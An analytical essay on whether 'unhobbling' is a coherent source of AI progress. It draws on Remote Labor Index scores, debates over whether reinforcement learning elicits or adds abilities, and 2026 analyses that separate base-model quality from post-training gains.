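No test measures everything Aschenbrenner expected of his remote worker, from exchanging messages with colleagues to working alone for weeks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues built in 2025 from real freelance projects, comes closer than most.

They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, then added some projects from elsewhere. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product a professional delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

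An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Judges agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about 6 projects in 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

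Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasons in about 400 evaluations. Almost half of the agents' products were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted or empty files. Some videos, for example, ran 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Many of the faults arose because the agents could not check and correct their own work, especially when that meant viewing a building from several sides or playing through a game. The agents succeeded mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data graphics.

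Aschenbrenner had named error correction as one of the few skills that models still needed to learn, so the diagnosis supports him. The score counts against his timetable, because sixteen months after the essay, and more than a year after o1, agents that could reason at length and use computers failed at about 39 projects out of 40. That was good evidence for anyone who thought in 2024 that the gap between chatbot and agent was large and hard to close.

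A year later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, scored 41.3% on the index. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, from about 6 projects in 240 to about 99. At that rate the gap no longer seems stubborn, though well over half of the projects remain.

The index tests whether an AI can do a freelancer's work, so even a perfect score would not show that it could serve as a drop-in remote worker. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client, such as tutoring, and work that depends on a team, such as managing a project. They also made sure each brief contained everything the job required. These choices make sense for a test that has to be repeatable, but they remove the colleagues, meetings and unwritten knowledge that make onboarding necessary.

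Epoch AI has run a test closer to employment, using tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the model that can do about two in five freelance projects as well as a professional. Epoch AI is a small organisation with an unusual line of work, so other employers might get different results.

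The scores don't show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% came from unhobbling. Fable 5.2 and the agents of 2025 differ in their base models, post-training, scaffolds and how long they think about a project, and each of these could have contributed. Aschenbrenner had suggested that a remote worker might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4. Testing that would require giving a base model from 2023 or 2024 the best post-training and software of 2026 and running it on the same projects. METR's study of GPT-4 followed this design. The original Remote Labor Index results contain only one such comparison, between GPT-5's two scaffolds, and the two differ by about two projects.

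## Do these interventions form a single category?

Even with the right experiment, researchers would have to agree on what counts as unhobbling before they could say how much of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from it. Several of the changes Aschenbrenner lists count as unhobbling under some of his three definitions but not others. This matters for his forecast because he treats unhobbling as a source of progress alongside compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the changes have little in common, there is not much reason to expect past ones to be a guide to future ones.

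### Four tests

Between them, the definitions suggest four questions to ask about any change:

1. Does it release an ability that the base model already has?
2. Can developers apply it to an existing base model, without pre-training a better one?
3. Does it cost little compared with pre-training?
4. Does it bring a step change in usefulness?

A stricter version of the second question would require the model's weights to stay the same, which would exclude training on human preferences (RLHF). Since RLHF is the first item on Aschenbrenner's list, the looser version is fairer to him. Under his broadest definition, these interventions usually cost little, but they don't have to.

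| Change | Releases an existing ability? | Works on an existing base model? | Cheap compared with pre-training? | Step change in usefulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Mostly | Yes, by changing its weights | Yes, under 2% of GPT-3's training compute | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes, though each answer costs more | Yes on multi-step problems, no on commonsense questions |
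| Scaffolding | Partly | Yes | Yes to build, sometimes very expensive to run | Small on short programs, probably large on repairing software |
| Tools | No for what the tool supplies, partly for knowing how to use it | Yes | Yes, under 0.1% for Toolformer | Yes for arithmetic and recent facts |
| Long context | Partly | Often not | Unclear | Yes for work with long documents |
| Memory | Partly for saved notes, no for continual learning | Yes for notes, unclear for continual learning | Yes for notes, unknown for continual learning | Not yet |
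| Computer use | Partly | Only if the model can process images | Unknown | Yes on well-defined tasks |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Disputed | Yes, by changing its weights | At first, but less and less | Yes |

RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, the first two items on Aschenbrenner's list, come closest to passing all four tests and best fit the image of a hobbled horse.

The fourth test can't distinguish unhobbling from other progress, because better base models pass it too. Neither can low cost, since a more efficient pre-training algorithm may cost almost nothing to adopt. That leaves the first two tests, which sometimes give different results.

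### Tools and long context

Tools pass the second test but largely fail the first. A developer can connect a calculator to a model without retraining the model from scratch, but the calculator's arithmetic was never in the weights, so the tool adds an ability rather than unlocking one the model already had.

The skill of using a tool well may be latent. Kannegieter doubted this in 2024, in a part of his critique headed "'Unhobbling' Isn't Enough". He argued that internet access would not make a model any better at deciding which tool to use, when to use it or whether to believe the result, because these decisions require general intelligence. He similarly argued that chain-of-thought works only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each one correctly.

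He was right that access to tools alone isn't enough. In METR's study of GPT-4, extra tools and a reward model helped much less than OpenAI's post-training. But he was too pessimistic about whether training could supply the judgement. Toolformer learned when to call five simple tools with very little fine-tuning, and the coding agents of 2026 routinely decide which files to open and which commands to run. So "giving a model tools" covers both adding something from outside the model and training the model, which may draw out an existing ability or teach a new one.

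Long context is nearly the reverse case. When Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang from a grammar book, it used a general skill at learning from reference material, which it had presumably acquired in pre-training. But developers can't always lengthen the context window of a finished model. They may have to train the model further on long documents, or change how the network compares tokens, which they decide before pre-training. A user who wants a much longer window may therefore need a new base model.

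Aschenbrenner calls long context a large gain in compute efficiency, which he treats as a separate source of progress from unhobbling. Anyone adding up the three sources would have to assign long context to one or the other to avoid counting it twice.

Computer use also depends on the base model, because reading a screen requires a model that can process images. For memory, the answer depends on the method. Saved notes leave the base model unchanged, whereas continual learning would keep changing its weights for as long as it was in use. After a year of continual learning, a company's model might differ from everyone else's in its knowledge as well as in what it could access, and there would be no fixed base model for the second test to refer to.

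### How cheap is reasoning training?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning once easily met the criterion of using little compute relative to pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training on most language models. Around September 2024, new techniques made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training.

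Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could get the same overall performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training a base model that cost $20 million. Its total spending would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly ten. Epoch AI warns that the figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

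OpenAI apparently used this opportunity for GPT-5. By Epoch AI's account, GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which made it the first numbered GPT model to take less than its immediate predecessor, yet it did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI could have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 itself, but this would have needed more experiments, more time and more good training problems than it had, and competitors were pressing it to release something. (The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once its experiments are included.)

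This kind of post-training could not stay cheap. According to one estimate quoted by Epoch AI, developers were increasing the compute they spent on it tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example above would become $20 million after four months, as much as the base model cost, and $200 million after eight. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within little more than a year, because post-training would by then take up a large part of the whole budget.

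If unhobbling had to be cheap, reasoning training would have stopped being unhobbling at some point on this curve, even though its effect on models had not changed. A technique's cost is a better indication of how long developers have been using it than of what kind of technique it is. When a cheap technique works well, companies spend more on it until it is no longer cheap. Pre-training also grew from the fairly small experiment of GPT-2 to runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

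### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or surface them?

The table marks the first test as disputed for reasoning training, and most of the argument over the word "unhobbling" now turns on this case. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 make the question sharper. Both companies published the pre-training loss of their models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, sets these losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

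| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their figures can be compared only within each company. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no long reasoning training, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

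These are the best figures so far for the second test. They suggest that a company can make a model far more capable while its base model stays about as good as before. They can't settle the first test, because loss measures only how well a base model predicts text. The figures fit two explanations: GPT-4o's base model may have had most of o3's ability all along, or reinforcement learning may have built new ability on top of it.

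The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the best-known case for the first explanation in an early 2025 Interconnects article, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert compares a model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. In the same way, he argues, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. When his own team improved the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, its average score on their tests rose from 35 to 48, with most of its pre-training unchanged.

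Lambert's main evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. Researchers had earlier fine-tuned models on worked solutions to teach them mathematics, and in one project scores kept rising as the number of examples grew to 14.3 million. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can take a model well past those scores. Lambert argues that the model must already have known most of the mathematics if so few problems are enough.

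The small number of problems used in reinforcement learning doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the ability, because the model may attempt each problem many times and learn from its own attempts. Andy Jones's Hex programs, for example, learned entirely by playing against themselves, so their skill can't have been latent in anything beforehand. A language model starts from a much better position than those programs did, which is a reason to think that it mostly builds on what it already has.

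Researchers had already debated a version of this question for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. A few thousand examples can change a model's style a great deal, but Lambert thinks the paper drew the wrong lesson from this, because gains in style don't always carry over to harder tasks. He notes that Meta would not have trained its own chat models on that data alone. A later paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, shows that post-training can teach new skills.

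The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, where it raised scores both with one attempt per problem and with 32. However, the base models were only partly trained, and a model that has finished pre-training may have less to gain.

Lambert accepts that post-training can teach a model new skills, but says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. He also says that, for now, drawing behaviour out of a model is far more efficient than teaching it, though this may eventually change. His position is more careful than the one the term "unhobbling" suggests, and it is probably about right. Reasoning training appears to both draw out existing behaviour and teach new skills, but nobody has measured the proportions for a leading model.

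How much reinforcement learning adds new ability, rather than bringing out what a model learned in pre-training, matters for forecasting. If it mostly brings out existing ability, its gains on any given base model should run out, and further progress will require a better base model. If it mostly adds ability, the gains can continue as long as developers can supply good problems and pay for the compute.

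### A step or a faster climb?

The first reasoning models produced something like a step change, a jump that happens once. In the figures above, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising by 16.6 points a year, so if Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale, that gap equals about eleven months of progress at that rate.

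But scores also kept rising faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in about April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, from October 2024. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either something else had already begun to speed up progress or, more likely, the scores are too sparse to date the change exactly.

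In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist split the trend by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company had therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Many people credited Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents speeding up its research, but nostalgebraist asked whether it might be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, which had reached Anthropic later.

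A hobble can be removed only once, so the metaphor doesn't fit a lasting change in speed. Reasoning training behaves more like a new input that developers can keep increasing, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. Because forecasters can plot the amount of that input, reasoning training is easier to forecast than the other changes on Aschenbrenner's list. It is also less like those changes and more like compute, which he put in a separate category.

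### Objections to the word

A self-described AI pessimist made the most direct attack on the idea in an online critique of the essay from 2024. The critic began with Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-4 was about as smart as a bright high-school student. If someone points out that GPT-4 can't do things that any such student can, Aschenbrenner can answer that it is hobbled. The claim then describes an imaginary, unhobbled GPT-4, so no failure by the real one could count against the claim.

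The critic was also unimpressed by the list of techniques. Chain-of-thought and scaffolding, in the critic's view, only improved a model's output slightly. Longer contexts and post-training implied training a new model, so it was misleading to speak of "unlocking" the old one. None of the techniques addressed what the critic considered central to general intelligence, the ability to recognise what one doesn't know and plan how to learn it. The critic argued that a preschooler has this ability and GPT-4 doesn't.

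The critic called the orders of magnitude in the essay "made up", because Aschenbrenner used them for compute, algorithms and capabilities without always saying which he meant. One reader replied that unhobbling can be measured in the same unit as compute and algorithms, by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. The reader agreed that such estimates were "hand-wavy" but said that this didn't make unhobbling unreal. The critic then conceded that the techniques do make models better, but saw no reason to expect the gains to grow exponentially.

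The reader was right about the unit, which is Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain. But the researchers didn't know how to combine the gains from several techniques, so the critic reasonably doubted a running total of orders of magnitude.

The objection that the idea can't be proved wrong is partly right. Some abilities can be tested for. A five-word prompt greatly raised InstructGPT's arithmetic scores, which showed that the ability was already there. In 2024 there was no such demonstration for month-long projects, so the claim that GPT-4 had most of the raw capability was a prediction. Much of it has since come true, at least on tasks that a computer can check, but the later models had a great deal of additional training, which the critic refused to call unlocking. The complaint about learning has held up best, because continual learning is still the least developed item on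 Aschenbrenner's list.

A more sympathetic reviewer, also writing in 2024, thought Aschenbrenner's framing unusual but at least partly correct. People had found that a chatbot did better work when they offered it a tip, and the reviewer reasoned that if such a simple trick helps, the model must have some intelligence it wasn't using. Most discussions of AI assumed instead that existing models needed some additional source of basic intelligence to come near human level. The reviewer couldn't tell whether most high-level algorithmic progress releases hidden intelligence or finds new sources of it, and alternated between the two views.

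That attitude still seems reasonable after two more years of evidence. The tip is a good example of the strong case because it contains no information about the task, but it is a poor guide to the other interventions. We can't infer how much ability is hidden from the fact that some is.

A simpler objection is that the word covers everything except the training of better base models. Aschenbrenner's broadest definition is close to this, and categories of this kind can be useful. Economists measure how much of a country's growth comes from more workers and more capital, and call the rest total factor productivity, which includes better machines, better management and much else. It is real and important, but naming it doesn't explain it, and its past growth is a weak guide to its future growth because its components have different causes. Unhobbling has the same strengths and weaknesses. It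 is a sensible name for the progress left over after accounting for compute and pre-training algorithms, but it becomes misleading when people treat it as an explanation and assume that everything left over must have been hidden in the base model.

### Where later writers draw the line

The word "unhobbling" spread a little after 2024. The Center for AI Policy, for example, used it in the title of its article on o1. But much of the later writing on the subject uses narrower terms and draws the category's boundary in different places.

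Lambert uses the term "elicitation" and applies it to training. His account doesn't depend on tools or scaffolding, which are central to Aschenbrenner's. It is broader in another respect, because Lambert counts everything after the end of *most* of pre-training as post-training. That includes the final stretch of pre-training, when developers give the model especially good text. Many would regard this stretch as part of building the base model. The Formula 1 comparison also gives the base model a role that the horse comparison doesn't. Lambert thinks that bigger base models can absorb more varied improvements, so progress in pre-training makes post-training faster. If he is right, pre-training and post-training multiply each other's effects, so neither can be given a fixed share of the total.

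Epoch AI uses compute to separate the pre-training run from whatever follows it. This let it make a forecast that Aschenbrenner's category could not have supported. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because companies would run out of cheap gains from post-training and return to larger runs. Epoch AI also noted that its boundary is unclear when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, since it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger one's. Unhobbling has the same problem. If a company uses a reasoning model to write text for its next base model, the work that unhobbled the first model also contributes to the pre-training of the second.

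The most useful redrawing for measurement came in November 2026. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, asked how fast models improve when the quality of the base model stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured how well their base models predicted new text. He then fitted the equation

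score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date),

where the score is the finished model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number c is the yearly improvement among models with equally good bases. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, and 6.9 / 13.3 is 52%. The interval for this share runs from 35% to 75%.

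So about half of the progress in these models came with time rather than with a better base model. Aschenbrenner had guessed that unhobbling was at least roughly comparable to each of his other two sources of progress, compute and pre-training algorithms. If all three contributed equally, holding base model quality constant would remove those two and leave a third of the progress. Ivanov's estimate is higher, and his interval just excludes a third, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's "at least".

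Ivanov's share is a residual, like total factor productivity. It includes reinforcement learning, better fine-tuning, longer thinking, and any pre-training change that improves test scores without improving text prediction. It leaves out most of what scaffolding and products add, because the index consists of benchmarks. Ivanov is far from certain that the result holds for the leading closed models.

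The split at OpenAI seems to have varied a great deal over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

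That would make those years the main period of unhobbling, in the broad sense of the word. But OpenAI measured perplexity on a small body of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a suspicion that the sudden bend in the curve comes from the measurement, though he doubts it. Pre-training may also have improved while the line was flat, because a company that finds a better algorithm can use it to make an equally good base model more cheaply, and this progress would not appear in the loss. Still, a forecaster can't safely project a share that can go from almost everything to perhaps half within a year or so.

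Kaplan's essay separates the two kinds of progress more clearly than Aschenbrenner could in 2024, because pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Loss therefore measures only the first kind, while capability scores combine both. But Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities doesn't separate better pre-training from better reinforcement learning. The scheme also has no separate category for scaffolding, tools or memory.

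Kaplan also gives a reason to doubt that the boundary would stay where it is if anything important depended on it. In response to Pachocki's suggestion that companies agree on common limits to pre-training loss, Kaplan expects, according to 机器之心, that they would turn to smaller base models with much more intensive reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. A company that did this would be continuing pre-training under another name, and would record the result as a gain from post-training.
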